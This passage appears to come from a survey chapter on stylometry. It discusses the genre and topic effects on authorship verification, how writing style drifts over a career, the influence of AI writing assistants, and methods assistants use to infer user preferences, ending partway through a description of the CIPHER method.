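Kiefer and colleagues ran their verifiers on the same data. Gemma raised the best F1 from 0.80 to about 0.87 for mixed pairs of articles and tweets, and from 0.79 to 0.90 for pairs of tweets. A version trained only on tweets still reached 0.86 on the mixed pairs, whereas on AVShift changing the training genre lowered the score by about 0.2. The researchers suggest that Gemma may be better at English than at German, but they caution that the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to language.

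### The most and least stable features

Kiefer and colleagues gave each feature the stability score described earlier, which is positive if authors differ from one another more than each author varies between genres.

| Genres compared | Average score | Features with a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.22 | 80% |
| Reviews and forum posts | 0.31 | 85% |
| Stories and forum posts | 0.19 | 75% |
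| Reviews and stories | −0.06 | 48% |

The verifiers performed best on reviews and forum posts, the pair with the most stable features. Otherwise, the scores predict verification performance poorly, since the verifiers performed better on reviews and stories than on stories and forum posts.

The most stable features across all three genres included some pairs of function words, such as "aber in" ("but in") and "nicht als" ("not as"); some part-of-speech sequences, such as a subordinating conjunction followed by an adjective and a noun; and some punctuation habits, such as runs of exclamation marks. The least stable features included text length, the share of five-letter words and many four-character sequences. Not all pairs of function words were stable, however, and "als er" ("when he") was among the least stable features.

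Kiefer and colleagues suggest that character sequences may be more sensitive to genre in general, but the lowest-scoring sequences on their list suggest a narrower explanation. Many are fragments of past-tense verbs, such as "hatt" from "hatte" ("had"), "konn" from "konnte" ("could") and the endings "gte" and "kte". Others are "er" ("he") and an opening quotation mark followed by "Ich" ("I"), which often begins a line of dialogue. Nearly everyone uses more of these in a story than in a review. Like the contractions in the invented example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, they may score low only because a change of genre shifts all writers' use of them together.

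The most stable features also depended on which genres were compared. Of the 100 most stable between reviews and forum posts, 27 were also among the 100 most stable between stories and forum posts, but only 8 were among the 100 most stable between reviews and stories. Two random sets of 100 from the roughly 4,600 features would share about two. For the 100 least stable features, the largest overlap was 43, between the two pairs that included stories, which is consistent with storytelling being the main cause of the instability. Across all features, the rankings for different genre pairs correlated moderately, at 0.42 to 0.72. Kiefer and colleagues therefore advise checking stability separately for each pair of genres instead of looking for one set of features that works for all of them.

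The scores at the very top of the ranking, which includes the symbols "#", "+" and the backslash, may also be misleading. Most people hardly ever use these symbols in prose, and rarity alone can produce a high score. Suppose that 99 writers never use "#" and one uses it three times per 1,000 words in forum posts but never in reviews or stories. Averaged over all 100 writers, the within-author spread is only 0.014. The between-author spread is 0.10, so the score is 1 − 0.014/0.10, or 0.86. The feature looks very stable even though the only person who uses it does so in just one genre. A common function word with a lower score may be more useful.

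### How weak features add up

Kiefer and colleagues also mapped the feature lists, placing similar ones close together, with a separate point for each author's texts in each genre. The points mostly grouped by genre, with a person's stories closer to other people's stories than to the same person's reviews. This can still be consistent with 80% of features being stable, because many small differences can add up. Invented figures show how their sum can persist when the genre changes.

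Two writers' averages might differ by 0.2 standard deviations on each of 400 independent features, where one standard deviation is the usual variation between texts by the same writer. If we use a single feature to assign texts to the two writers, with a cut-off halfway between their averages, we will be wrong about 46% of the time. If we instead add up all 400 features, reversing the sign where necessary so that the first writer always has the higher average, the difference between the writers grows to 400 × 0.2 = 80. The chance variation grows only to √400 = 20, because independent variations partly cancel out. The writers are then 80/20 = 4 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them is wrong about 2% of the time.

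Next, both writers move from reviews to stories. The change of genre shifts 320 features by 0.1 standard deviations, which is less than the difference between the writers, and the other 80 by a full standard deviation. Compared one at a time, 80% of the features are stable. But the total distance between the genres is √(320 × 0.1² + 80 × 1²), or about 9.1, while the distance between the writers is still 4, so a map of their texts would show two groups, one for each genre.

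The writers remain recognisable because a change of genre shifts some features towards the first writer's style and others towards the second's. If the directions are random, these shifts largely cancel out when the features are added together, and the combined score typically moves by about 0.5, compared with the gap of 4 between the writers. The differences between the writers add up because we chose the sign of each feature so that they would.

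Real features are correlated, so the true gain is smaller. "hatt" and "atte", for example, mostly count the same word. If the 400 features consisted of 100 groups of four that always rose and fell together, they would count as only 100 features, and the writers would be 0.2 × √100 = 2 standard deviations apart. The error rate would be about 16%. Weak correlations can shrink the gap even more if all the features share them. Whenever a writer tells an anecdote, past-tense verbs, "he" and "was" all become more frequent. If every two features had a correlation of just 0.05 in the direction that separates the writers, the gap would shrink from 4 standard deviations to about 0.9.

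The calculation also assumes that we know both writers' averages. A verifier given two texts by unknown writers has to rely on the features that usually distinguish people, which helps explain why its F1 is well below what a gap of 4 would allow.

### The Corneille brothers

The same function word can be stable for one writer and not for another. Schöch and Riddell, in *Progress Through Regression*, studied 108 French plays by eight seventeenth-century authors, including the brothers Pierre and Thomas Corneille. They cut the plays into 1,605 sections of about 1,000 words and counted the 100 most frequent function words. Three of their examples, in occurrences per 1,000 words, are:

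| Word | Pierre, comedy | Pierre, tragedy | Thomas, comedy | Thomas, tragedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "est" (is) | 22.0 | 20.9 | 31.6 | 24.7 |
| "par" (by, through) | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| "au" (to the) | 5.1 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

Pierre used "est" and "par" at almost the same rate in both genres, while Thomas changed his use of both words. Only Pierre changed his use of "au", though not by much. Schöch and Riddell note that Thomas often used "par" for causes connected with feelings or moral principles, as in "par bonté" ("out of kindness"), and apparently gave such explanations more often in his tragedies.

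These are interactions between person and situation, and they affect which words an investigator can use. "Par" helps identify which brother wrote a scene in tragedies but not in comedies. "Est" helps in both genres because Thomas used it more than Pierre in each, even though Thomas's own rate changed a lot between them. The three words are examples selected from 100, and some contrasts of this kind would appear by chance.

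The test on all 100 words is therefore more convincing. Schöch and Riddell compared statistical models that predicted the author of sections not used to fit them. One model accounted for how often each author wrote in each genre but gave each word the same weight in every genre. Another also allowed the weights to differ by genre. The separate weights reduced the error rate from 23% to 19% for comedies, from 22% to 10% for tragicomedies and from 15% to 13% for tragedies. Part of the gain may arise because different authors dominate each genre, so the model has to distinguish between different authors each time. Schöch and Riddell reply that the Corneille brothers account for most of the comedies and tragedies, and the separate weights helped there too.

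Conventions can also differ within one work. In a study of 10,000 novels, Yadav and colleagues found that passages near the middle were the easiest to attribute to their authors, while those at the beginning and end were the hardest. They suggest that writers have less freedom in openings, which have to introduce people and places, and in endings, which have to resolve the plot. The Czech letters showed a similar pattern.

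### Topic leakage

Restricting a program to function words limits how much it can learn about subject matter, but doesn't exclude it. Embedding models and language models work on the whole text, so they can also recognise a writer by topic. *The Million Authors Corpus*, a collection of Wikipedia contributions in dozens of languages, was created out of concern that verifiers tested on one kind of text can seem valid while relying on topic. The journalists' texts carry this risk, because 97.6% of the 500 journalists in the test set write their articles mainly on one topic. A sports reporter probably tweets about sport too, so a program could link the articles and tweets without detecting any style. This may partly explain why verifiers score higher on these data than on AVShift.

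Ma and colleagues tested how topic affects authorship verification by comparing results on tweets about all subjects with results on tweets about global politics only. The n-gram verifier's accuracy fell from 69.4% to 52.2%, and the best prompted language model's fell from 84.9% to 65.9%. The researchers think verifiers rely on shared topic to identify a shared author, which fails when every pair has the same topic.

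Attribution was sometimes more accurate when all the articles shared a topic. With 75 candidates, the n-gram method correctly attributed 65.8% of articles when all were about global politics, compared with 45.6% when the topics varied. Ma and colleagues explain that a single topic has a smaller vocabulary, so an individual's favorite words stand out more. However, the two sets contained different journalists, who may not have been equally easy to tell apart.

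A common precaution is to test a program on topics absent from its training data. In *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) argue that this often fails. They use the term "topic leakage" when supposedly new test topics resemble the training topics. For example, a widely used collection of fan fiction counts *X-Men: Evolution* and *X-Men: The Movie* as separate topics, but a program that learns to rely on characters' names in one can do the same in the other.

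Researchers built a stricter test by choosing 70 fictional worlds that were as unlike one another as possible. They also built a verifier meant to depend on topic by hiding the most frequent words, which left mainly words such as "dogs" and "garden". It achieved an F1 of 0.85 when the worlds were chosen at random and 0.83 in the stricter test. A verifier that used character sequences from the full texts scored 0.92 in both. Most of the performance could therefore be achieved without function words. Not all of that is topic leakage, since preferring "garden" to "yard" is a stylistic choice, but a high score in a test with new topics does not prove that a program has learned style.

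The opposite experiment removes the style and keeps the content. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), a language model wrote abstracts of research papers in a neutral style, using the same outlines. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the authors fell from 53.2% to 31.0%, still far above chance. The paper warns that the two figures are not pure measures of style and content, but the classifier evidently used both.

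The same uncertainty affects a result from Reddit. For people who posted in only a few communities, Yadav and colleagues' program gave the true author an average probability of nearly 0.85. The figure dropped quickly for people active in many communities. Yadav and colleagues think it likely both that these people adapt their style to each community and that someone who always discusses the same thing is easy to recognise. When they tested the program on communities left out of the training data, its performance fell, but a substantial part of the signal remained.

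### Attempts to separate style from content

The cleanest way to separate style from content is to use texts that say the same thing in different styles. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) did this with English translations of the Bible. They trained one program on different passages from each of two translations, so that a passage's content revealed its translation. The program identified the translation correctly 94.9% of the time when content was still a clue, but only 55.3% of the time when both translations covered the same passages, where guessing would give 50%. A second program, trained on the same passages from both translations, scored about 87% in either test. Because the experiment concerns translations, it does not show how much authorship programs rely on content, but it does show that a program can score very high while depending almost entirely on content.

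Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, trained language models to match texts by the same author. For each of 197,559 authors, they kept the two texts with the least similar content, so the models could not rely on a shared subject. In the test, the system had to find a text by the same author in another genre among tens of thousands of candidates. One author, for instance, had written both instructions for making a curtain tie-back and a news report on earthquakes. The final system ranked a correct text among its top eight in 48.3% of cases in a set of longer texts and in 68.4% of cases in a set of shorter ones. Two methods that compare only content stayed below 1%.

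Since subject matter was almost useless in this test, the result is good evidence that some of a writer's style carries over to a new genre and topic. However, the research programme commissioned the texts to be matched, while the background texts came from the web, so the system may have narrowed the search partly by learning to recognise commissioned texts.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that training a model to ignore topic can teach it to use topic in the opposite way. At one stage of training, the model sees a text, another by the same author, and several by other people. When all the texts by other people resembled the first one in content, the model learned that a text on the same subject must be by someone else, so it was still relying on topic rather than style. It succeeded in 34.8% of cases on the longer texts, compared with 42.1% without this stage. The problem was solved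 when the texts by other people also included some that resembled the author's second text and some chosen at random.

Another approach is to represent style and content separately. Man, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, trained one network to embed style and another to embed content. A third component had to reconstruct the text from both embeddings. It also had to judge from two style embeddings whether the authors were the same, and from two content embeddings whether the topics were similar, and to explain its answers in words. In a test covering five kinds of web text, the full system placed the right author among the top eight in 72.2% of cases, compared with 58.3% when a single network handled both style and content. The separation helped attribution, but the design assumes that style and content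 are independent, and the style embedding may still contain some content.

*One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that requires no training on authors. A language model first rewrites two texts in a neutral style. A model then receives the neutral and original versions of the first text as an example, together with the neutral version of the second. The method measures the probability the model assigns to the second text's original wording. The neutral version already supplies the content, so if the example makes the original wording more probable, the two texts are likely to share a style. On one set of English fan fiction, the method identified the author in 89.0% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the best embedding model tested. Miralles-González and colleagues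 claim that asking for a neutral style works in practice, but not that a truly neutral style exists.

They also doubt that style and content can be fully separated, and cite an earlier study by Mikros and Argiri in which many features expected to be neutral varied with topic. Some habits, such as Charles Moore's tendency to argue through anecdotes, belong to both style and content, so a program that ignored everything connected with content would miss them.

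## How a person's style changes over the years

Kiefer and colleagues tested whether a program can still recognize that two texts are by the same person when they were written years apart. They used the archive of the German fan-fiction site, which goes back to 2004. They sorted pairs of texts from the same genre into ten groups, from those written less than a year apart to those written nine to ten years apart. Within each group, same-author and different-author pairs had the same range of gaps, so the program could not use the gap to tell them apart.

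On reviews, the fine-tuned Gemma model's F1 fell from 0.90 in the first group to 0.69 in the last, barely above the 0.67 it would get by calling every pair a match. On stories and forum posts it fell by only about 0.08, perhaps because it started lower and had less room to fall. Each group of reviews had only 446 pairs, but chance would typically move the score by just 0.02 or 0.03, so it can't explain a drop of 0.21. Much of the decline had already occurred once the texts were more than a year apart. Kiefer and colleagues conclude that verification in high-stakes cases is reliable only for texts written within a fairly short time of each other.

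Part of this decline may have causes other than drift in style. Topic leakage probably helps more with reviews from the same week, which may concern the same characters, than with reviews written ten years apart. The groups also contain different people, because only those who stayed on the site for nine years can supply a pair nine years apart. If many of them joined as teenagers, their style may have changed faster than that of people going from forty to fifty.

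### Tweets and emails over four years

People also seem to change at different speeds. Azarbonyad, Dehghani and colleagues (2015), in *Time-Aware Authorship Attribution for Short Text Streams*, studied tweets by 133 people over 46 months and emails by 15 employees of the energy company Enron over 45 months. They compared the four-character sequences in each month's messages with those in the same person's first two months. On average, the tweets slowly became less similar to the early ones. But the trends varied widely, and some people's messages became more like their early ones as time went on. (The published figures on this variation need some caution. The standard deviation given for the Enron trends is larger than their reported range allows.)

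Azarbonyad and colleagues then used these trends to improve authorship attribution. Their method builds a separate profile of each author for each month, and gives a new message the following score for each candidate:

score = sum over past months of (weight for the month's age × probability of the message given that month's profile)

The weight falls in a straight line as the months get older. In a general version, it falls at the same rate for everyone. In a personal version, the rate depends on how quickly that person's messages moved away from their early ones. The researchers built the profiles from the oldest 90% of each person's messages and tested them on the newest 10%. With a threshold at which the program correctly attributed 30% of all messages, the precision was:

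| Messages | No weighting by age | Same weighting for everyone | Personal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Emails | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Giving less weight to old messages barely helped when the reduction was the same for everyone, but it helped a lot when the reduction was adapted to each person. Knowing that people change on average is therefore not much use without knowing who has changed. Some of the change is probably in subject matter, because four-character sequences include pieces of names and technical terms. An Enron employee who moved to a new project would have stopped using some of them.

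### Six French novelists

Four years is short compared with a writing career. Cafiero, Ing and colleagues (2025), in *I Am Too Old For This Style!*, studied novels by Balzac, Dumas, Sand, Sue, Verne and Zola, who each wrote for about two decades or more. They cut the novels into overlapping 5,000-word passages and measured only how often function words appeared. They tried to identify the author of passages from a given year by comparing them with the author's works from at least 1, 5, 10 or 15 years earlier, and did the same with later works. The one-year gap was the control, since a style should hardly change in that time.

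They used two methods. The first tests whether a passage is closer to the author's other passages or to passages by "impostors", other French novelists of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. It repeats the comparison 1,000 times, each time with a random 35% of the function words, and gives a score near 1 if the passage is consistently closer to the author's. The second method, a support vector machine, learns a boundary between the author's passages and the impostors' and estimates the probability that a new passage lies on the author's side.

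Confidence fell for both methods as the gap grew. The first method's confidence fell by four to five percentage points over 15 years. Its average score correlated with the length of the gap at −0.97, and Cafiero and colleagues describe the decline as nearly linear, though four gap lengths are too few to establish its shape. The support vector machine's average probability fell from 0.95 at one year to 0.92 at five, 0.88 at ten and 0.81 at fifteen.

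These losses are small compared with the drop for fan-fiction reviews, but this does not mean that novelists change less than reviewers. A 5,000-word passage contains far more evidence than a typical 184-word review, and the verifiers used for novelists could compare it with many known passages, whereas Gemma could compare a review with only one other.

Some of the six were much easier to recognise than others. After a gap of 15 years, Zola and Verne still scored above 0.95 with the first method, while Sue scored below 0.89. Cafiero and colleagues point out that Zola and Verne kept to one dominant genre, whereas Sand and Sue wrote in several, and that Sue's novels range from very short to extremely long. Some of the apparent change over the years may therefore come from changes of genre. Dumas also worked with ghostwriters, so his style could seem to change because he had switched assistants.

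### Are late texts easier to recognise?

Cafiero and colleagues also found it easier to recognise a late text from early ones than an early text from late ones. They suggest that novelists keep their old habits and add new ones, so an early novel would lack some of the habits that mark the late ones.

The two methods agree on this only on average. With a gap of 15 years, Zola and Verne had these scores:

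| Author and method | Late text, early works known | Early text, late works known |
|---|---|---|
| Zola, impostors | 0.982 | 0.996 |
| Zola, support vector machine | 0.892 | 0.779 |
| Verne, impostors | 0.959 | 0.992 |
| Verne, support vector machine | 0.897 | 0.817 |

For both men, the early texts were easier for the first method and the late texts were easier for the second. Averaged over all six authors, the first method scores only 1.3 percentage points higher on late texts than on early ones. The second shows a larger difference for everyone except Dumas, but partly because its score for late texts rises again at 15 years after falling at 10. Cafiero and colleagues find this rebound hard to interpret and think it may show that the method is vulnerable to accidental changes.

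A control with random pairings does not settle the matter. The tendency for later texts to be easier persisted weakly with the first method and disappeared with the second. Cafiero and colleagues interpret both results as support for their view, but they warn that there are few samples at 15 years. For example, Balzac's works in the collection run from 1829 to 1848, so a 15-year gap can only link the first five years with the last five.

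Another study suggests that some writers develop in the opposite way. *Does "Late Style" Exist?*, which measures how distinctive each work is within an author's output, found that Proust's first novel was his most distinctive and his last published one was very undistinctive. Style plausibly accumulates over some novelists' careers, but this is far from established as a rule.

### Steady drift and early settling

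If a novelist's style changes steadily in one direction, it should be possible to estimate from style alone when a novel was written. Cafiero and colleagues had only publication dates, but Seminck, Gambette and colleagues (2021) assembled a collection of French fiction that records the year each work was written. *The Evolution of the Idiolect over the Lifetime* uses this collection to study 11 nineteenth-century authors. It counts "motifs", patterns that combine words with grammatical categories, and measures how much an author's works differ in their use of them. For 10 of the 11 authors, these differences followed the order of writing more closely than expected by chance. A program could then accurately predict the year a work was written for most of the authors.

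This is evidence that style drifts in a consistent direction. The pattern would not appear if a writer's style merely varied from book to book, or changed for a decade and then changed back. Similar methods work in English. Cafiero and colleagues cite a study of eleven English-language authors in which simple n-gram counts separated early from late works with about 90% accuracy.

Computer scientists' writing style seems to become more stable after their first few years of publishing. Lazebnik and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Computational Model for Individual Scholars' Writing Style Dynamics*, analysed papers by about 570,000 computer scientists. They used a neural network to represent the style of each paper as 1,024 numbers, and measured how far each new paper was from the same person's previous three. The distance was large and erratic for roughly the first 12 papers, then became small and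 steady. On average, scholars reached this point about four years after they began to publish. New graduates also moved away from their advisors' style, and this distance levelled off after about 14 papers.

The figure of 13 papers depends on how small a change counts as settled. Scholars settled after an average of 13.3 papers under the strictest of five thresholds and 5.2 under the loosest. Style can also keep changing after it settles. If each of a scholar's next 50 papers differs from the one before by 0.01 and the changes go in random directions, they mostly cancel out, leaving the scholar about 0.01 × √50 = 0.07 from the starting point. If the changes all go in the same direction, the distance is 0.50. The change from one paper to the next is the same in both cases, so settling early is compatible with the slow drift of the French novelists.

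The way Lazebnik and Rosenfeld handled co-authored papers may also make scholars look more consistent than they are. They used a program to divide each paper into passages of uniform style, then assigned each passage to the co-author whose earlier style it most resembled. If a scholar wrote a passage in a style unusual for them, this rule might assign it to a colleague. As a check, the researchers showed that the passages assigned to each person were more alike in style than they would be under random assignment, but a rule that matches similar passages would produce this result even if it often chose the wrong person.

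### Gradual drift and sudden breaks

A writer's last books may differ from the earlier ones because of a gradual change or a sudden one. Suppose a novelist uses "that" 10 times per 1,000 words in her first book, and the rate rises by 0.1 with each book after it. Her first 30 books average 11.45 and the next three average 13.1. Someone who compared only these averages might conclude that something happened to her after the thirtieth book, although her style changed at the same slow pace throughout. Only a large departure from the trend, such as 15 or 16 uses per 1,000 words in the last three books, would be evidence of a break.

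This matters for studies that look for signs of dementia in an author's writing. Earlier researchers found that Agatha Christie's last novels differed from her previous ones and suggested Alzheimer's disease as the cause, although no doctor had diagnosed it. In *Tracking The Evolution of Literary Style Via Dirichlet-Multinomial Change Point Regression*, Ross (2019) objects that such comparisons cannot distinguish an abrupt change in style from gradual drift. He developed a method that can, and applied it to 62 of Christie's novels and 35 Discworld novels by Terry Pratchett, who announced in December 2007 that he had Alzheimer's. Ross left out the six Discworld books for young adults because their style seemed slightly different.

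For each book, Ross counted the 200 most common words and put all the rest into one further category. He then fitted four models. In the first, the rate at which the author uses each word never changes. In the second, each rate follows a trend from book to book. In the third, the rates are constant but can jump at one or more points in the series. The fourth allows both trends and jumps, so each word can have a new level and a new trend after a break. An algorithm searches for the number and position of the breaks that give the best score:

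score = log-likelihood − (number of parameters / 2) × log(number of books)

The log-likelihood is higher when a model fits the counts better. The second term penalizes complexity, because otherwise the model with the most breaks would always score highest. Adding a break to the drift model adds 403 parameters: a new level and a new slope for each of the 201 categories, and the position of the break. With 35 books, the penalty for these parameters is about 716 points.

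| Model | Pratchett | Christie |
|---|---|---|
| Constant style | −35,875 | −61,575 |
| Gradual drift | −35,554 | −60,890 |
| Sudden breaks | −35,682 | −61,127 |
| Drift and breaks | −35,541 | −60,894 |

Scores closer to zero are better. For Pratchett, the best model has drift and a single break, right after *Making Money* (2007). Adding the break improved the fit by about 729 points, so this model scored 13 points better than drift alone after the penalty. For Christie, drift alone was best, and Ross found no break before her last three novels. He notes that Alzheimer's could still have affected features he did not measure.

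The method also has to allow for ordinary variation between books. A standard model treats each word as an independent random draw with fixed probabilities, which implies that books of this length should be very similar. When Ross applied this model to Pratchett's novels, he found seven breaks, because it counted normal differences between novels as changes of style. He found only one with the model he preferred, the Dirichlet-multinomial, which lets the probabilities vary from book to book.

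To test how often the method gives false alarms, Ross shuffled Pratchett's books into 10,000 random orders. The method reported drift or a break in only 127 of them, or about 1.3%. This is good evidence that Pratchett's style changed in some way over time, but weaker evidence for the break, because shuffling removes the drift too. A better test would simulate authors who drift without a break and count how often the method finds one anyway. The method did find drift without a break in one real author, Christie, but the evidence for Pratchett's break still rests on three books.

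Even if the break is real, the disease may not have changed Pratchett's style directly. He partly switched from typing to dictating to an assistant, and Ross names this as a possible factor. People's speech differs from their writing, so dictation could change even a healthy author's use of function words.

An abrupt change of outlook may have a similar effect. Cafiero and colleagues describe a study of the Japanese writer Arata Osada, whose ideology changed radically after the Second World War. A neural verifier attributed many of his later works to other people, often with high confidence. An investigator who knew only Osada's earlier texts might have wrongly ruled him out as the author of the later ones.

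### Personal change and change in the language

A writer's style can also drift because everyone's does. *Words that Have Made History, or Modeling the Dynamics of Linguistic Changes* describes tests on a collection of about 400 million words of American English from 1810 to 2009. Using the 1,000 most frequent words, a program could distinguish texts written before a given date from those written after it better than chance in every period tested. The texts of someone who only kept up with the language would therefore be datable even if the writer developed no personal habits. The success in dating French novels does not show how much of the drift was personal. The team's project page at ENS-PSL, a university in Paris, lists this as a question for later experiments.

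An authorship verifier given the date of each text could correct for a shift that all writers share, but not for personal drift, which changes the writers' rank order.

In *Temporal predictive regression models for linguistic style analysis*, Klaussner and Vogel (2018) separated changes in an author's style from changes in the language by comparing Mark Twain and Henry James with a reference collection of American texts of many kinds from 1860 to 1919. In earlier work, they had trained a model to predict the year of a text from the frequencies of words marked for their grammatical role. Its typical error was 4 years on new texts from the reference collection, but 15.4 years for Twain and 20.3 for James. Both were worse than a simple baseline for the two authors' texts, which had an error of 13.2 years.

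Klaussner and Vogel take these errors as a sign that Twain's and James's styles were rather different from general language, James's more so than Twain's. But a novelist who always sounded 20 years behind the times would be misdated by 20 years throughout his career even if his style changed in step with the language, so the errors do not show that Twain and James changed differently from everyone else. Genre may also contribute to the errors, since the reference collection includes kinds of text that Twain and James did not write.

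Comparing trends in individual features is more informative. Constructions with "there", such as "there is", became more common in Twain, in James and in the reference collection, so this change was probably not personal. Over time, both authors also used certain noun phrases less, such as an article followed by two nouns, and referred less often to parts of the body. Klaussner and Vogel found neither decline in the reference collection. These declines are more likely to be personal, though both authors may have been following a fashion in fiction. Ruling that out would require a comparison with other novelists of the period.

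### Human writers and language models

Language models offer a comparison, because a given version of a model does not change over time. For *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) collected 6,086 texts by 412 people who had written for at least five consecutive years: abstracts by researchers, posts by Reddit users and articles by journalists. Three models each wrote a counterpart to every text, with the same topic, keywords and length. In one version of the experiment, the models also received summaries of what they had written for earlier years.

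Cao and colleagues averaged each writer's texts from each year into a single point, then added up the distances between consecutive years. They did this separately for vocabulary, for meaning, and for a set of 20 features that includes sentence length, emotional tone and automated estimates of personality. Depending on the model, 75% to 85% of the people moved further in meaning than their artificial counterparts, and 76% to 97% moved further on the 20 features, but only 20% to 33% moved further in vocabulary. The summaries made little difference to this pattern. A classifier that used only how irregularly the 20 features changed from year to year distinguished people from models with 94% accuracy, compared with 75% for always answering "model".

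Cao and colleagues describe this as human drift that the models fail to reproduce, but their measure also counts fluctuation. The 100 researchers contributed 500 abstracts over five years, an average of one each per year, so the distance between two years is just the distance between two abstracts. It would be large for an author whose papers differed a lot, even if they followed no trend. The human texts also change in meaning partly because people take up new subjects, which the keywords given to the models only partly convey. The experiment shows that people's writing varies more from year to year than the output of these models, which are all small or early by the standards of late 2026, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is lasting change.

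### Writing with AI assistance

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a person's texts may also have changed because an AI assistant helped to write them. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), a preprint later published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, provides evidence that the widespread use of language models as writing assistants is making people's writing more alike. Kiefer and colleagues cite this paper and a 2024 study by Richburg, Bao and Carpuat, which suggests that different authors can look more similar when they write with AI, so authorship verifiers wrongly report a match more often.

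Kiefer and colleagues found no such effect on the fan-fiction site. They divided the texts into four periods, the last from 2023 to 2025. For each period, they trained Gemma on the other three and tested it on pairs written at most three years apart. The scores differed between periods but not in any consistent order. For forum posts, F1 was highest in the AI era, at 0.74. For stories, it was lowest from 2017 to 2022, at 0.70, before most people had access to such assistants.

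This is weak evidence that AI assistance leaves style intact. Nobody labelled the texts for AI use, and there may have been little of it, since Kiefer and colleagues note that fan-fiction communities tend to have reservations about AI-generated writing. Both texts in a pair also came from the same period, so the test shows whether people were still distinguishable from one another after 2022, but not whether they still wrote as they had before. Someone who adopted an assistant in 2023 and used it for everything might be consistent from then on, and the test would miss the change.

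Using an assistant for only some texts can make a person's writing look less consistent even if their own habits don't change. In the invented example from the beginning, Ana, Ben and Chloe used "but" at different rates, and the word had a stability score of 0.75 across emails, reviews and messages. Suppose an assistant writes all their emails and uses "but" 8 times per 1,000 words for everyone, while their reviews and messages stay the same. The average spread within each writer's texts grows from 0.82 to 1.41, because their emails no longer match their other texts. The spread between writers shrinks from 3.27 to 2.05, so the score falls to 1 − 1.41/2.05 = 0.31.

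Controlled experiments avoid the problem of missing labels, because the researchers know which texts had help. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes a measure called the idiolect erasure rate. A program learns to recognise authors from their original messages, and the rate is how many percentage points its accuracy falls when an assistant rewrites those messages. If the program identified 80% of the originals and 55% of the rewritten messages, the rate would be 25. The same assistant's rate can vary with the program, the texts and the instructions. The study therefore uses both a program that counts features and a neural one, since a rewrite might prevent one from recognising an author but not the other.

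The kind of AI help matters too. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares 45,000 texts written by people or by one of eight language models with 273,420 texts that models edited following 31 instructions. Editing left measurable traces, but they differed substantially from the traces in texts that models wrote from scratch. Looking for the typical features of AI-generated text is therefore not enough to estimate how much assistance has changed someone's style. A person's style may also change differently depending on whether an assistant corrects their drafts or writes them.

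The experiment by Baumler and colleagues showed that people do not fully undo an assistant's influence when they revise its drafts. They may also feel that the text is less their own. In *Who Owns the Text?*, 176 people wrote an email alone and then a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions. Their sense of ownership was 0.85 to 1 point lower for the assisted texts on a seven-point scale, though the difference in tasks may account for some of this. Suggestions in the user's own style restored only part of this sense of ownership. They also increased the AI's share of the text, so any errors in imitating the user's style would reach more of the final version.

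These experiments concern texts that people wrote with help, so they do not show whether assistance also changes how people write without it. Testing this would require unassisted writing from the same people before and after months of use, along with writing from people who had no assistance. Writers do at least seem to react to what they know about AI style. Cao and colleagues cite a study of scientific abstracts by Geng and Trotta, which found that words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much rarer once researchers had identified them as typical of ChatGPT, while more ordinary academic words continued to spread. The abstracts alone do not show whether the scientists had stopped writing "delve" themselves or were deleting it from an assistant's drafts.

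## How assistants infer preferences from a user's writing

An assistant that writes for someone usually has only a few of that person's texts to learn from. Developers can put these texts in the prompt as examples for a language model to imitate, or have a model infer the person's preferences from the texts and put a description of them in the prompt instead. Neither approach changes the model. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) warns that training a separate version of the model for each of millions of users would be expensive, and that the extra training could invalidate the safety tests the original model had passed.

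### Samples in the prompt

The simplest method is to show a model some of a person's texts and tell it to write another like them. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) does this with Amazon reviews, using two prompts. The short prompt contains several reviews by one person and tells the model to learn the style and review a product from a given category. The longer one explains that style includes sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone. It also forbids copying sentences or phrases, because a model could otherwise seem to imitate someone well by repeating their words.

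*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on emails, news articles, blogs and forum posts by 400 real authors. For each test text, a model received a summary of the content and five other texts by the same author, then wrote its own version. Because the content was fixed, the researchers could focus on style, which they assessed with programs for authorship attribution and verification, a comparison of style features, and a detector of AI-generated text. The models partly matched the authors' styles in news and emails but struggled with blogs and forum posts. Their texts remained easy to detect as AI-written, and adding more samples helped little.

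The conventions of news and business email may explain some of the difference, since a model that follows them already writes something close to what any author would. The study used models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer models may do better. Wang and colleagues assume that people keep a fairly stable style in everyday writing, but their test depended on only part of that assumption, because each author's samples came from the same kind of text the model had to write.

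Samples also contain typos, signs of haste and details specific to their subject, and users can't see which of these a model will imitate. A preference description is easier to check, but one drawn from a single sample, like those in *Who Owns the Text?*, can't show which traits the user would repeat in another text.

### CIPHER

CIPHER, the method that Gao and colleagues introduced, builds up its descriptions over many tasks by observing how the user edits the assistant's drafts. It works as follows:

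1. The program turns the new task, such as notes for an email, into an embedding and finds the most similar earlier tasks (one or five in the experiments).
2. A language model merges the preference descriptions from those tasks into one.
3. The assistant writes a draft that follows the merged description.
4. The user edits the draft or accepts it as it is.
5. If the edits are very small, the program stores the description it has just used. If they are larger, a language model compares the two versions and writes a new description that explains the changes.

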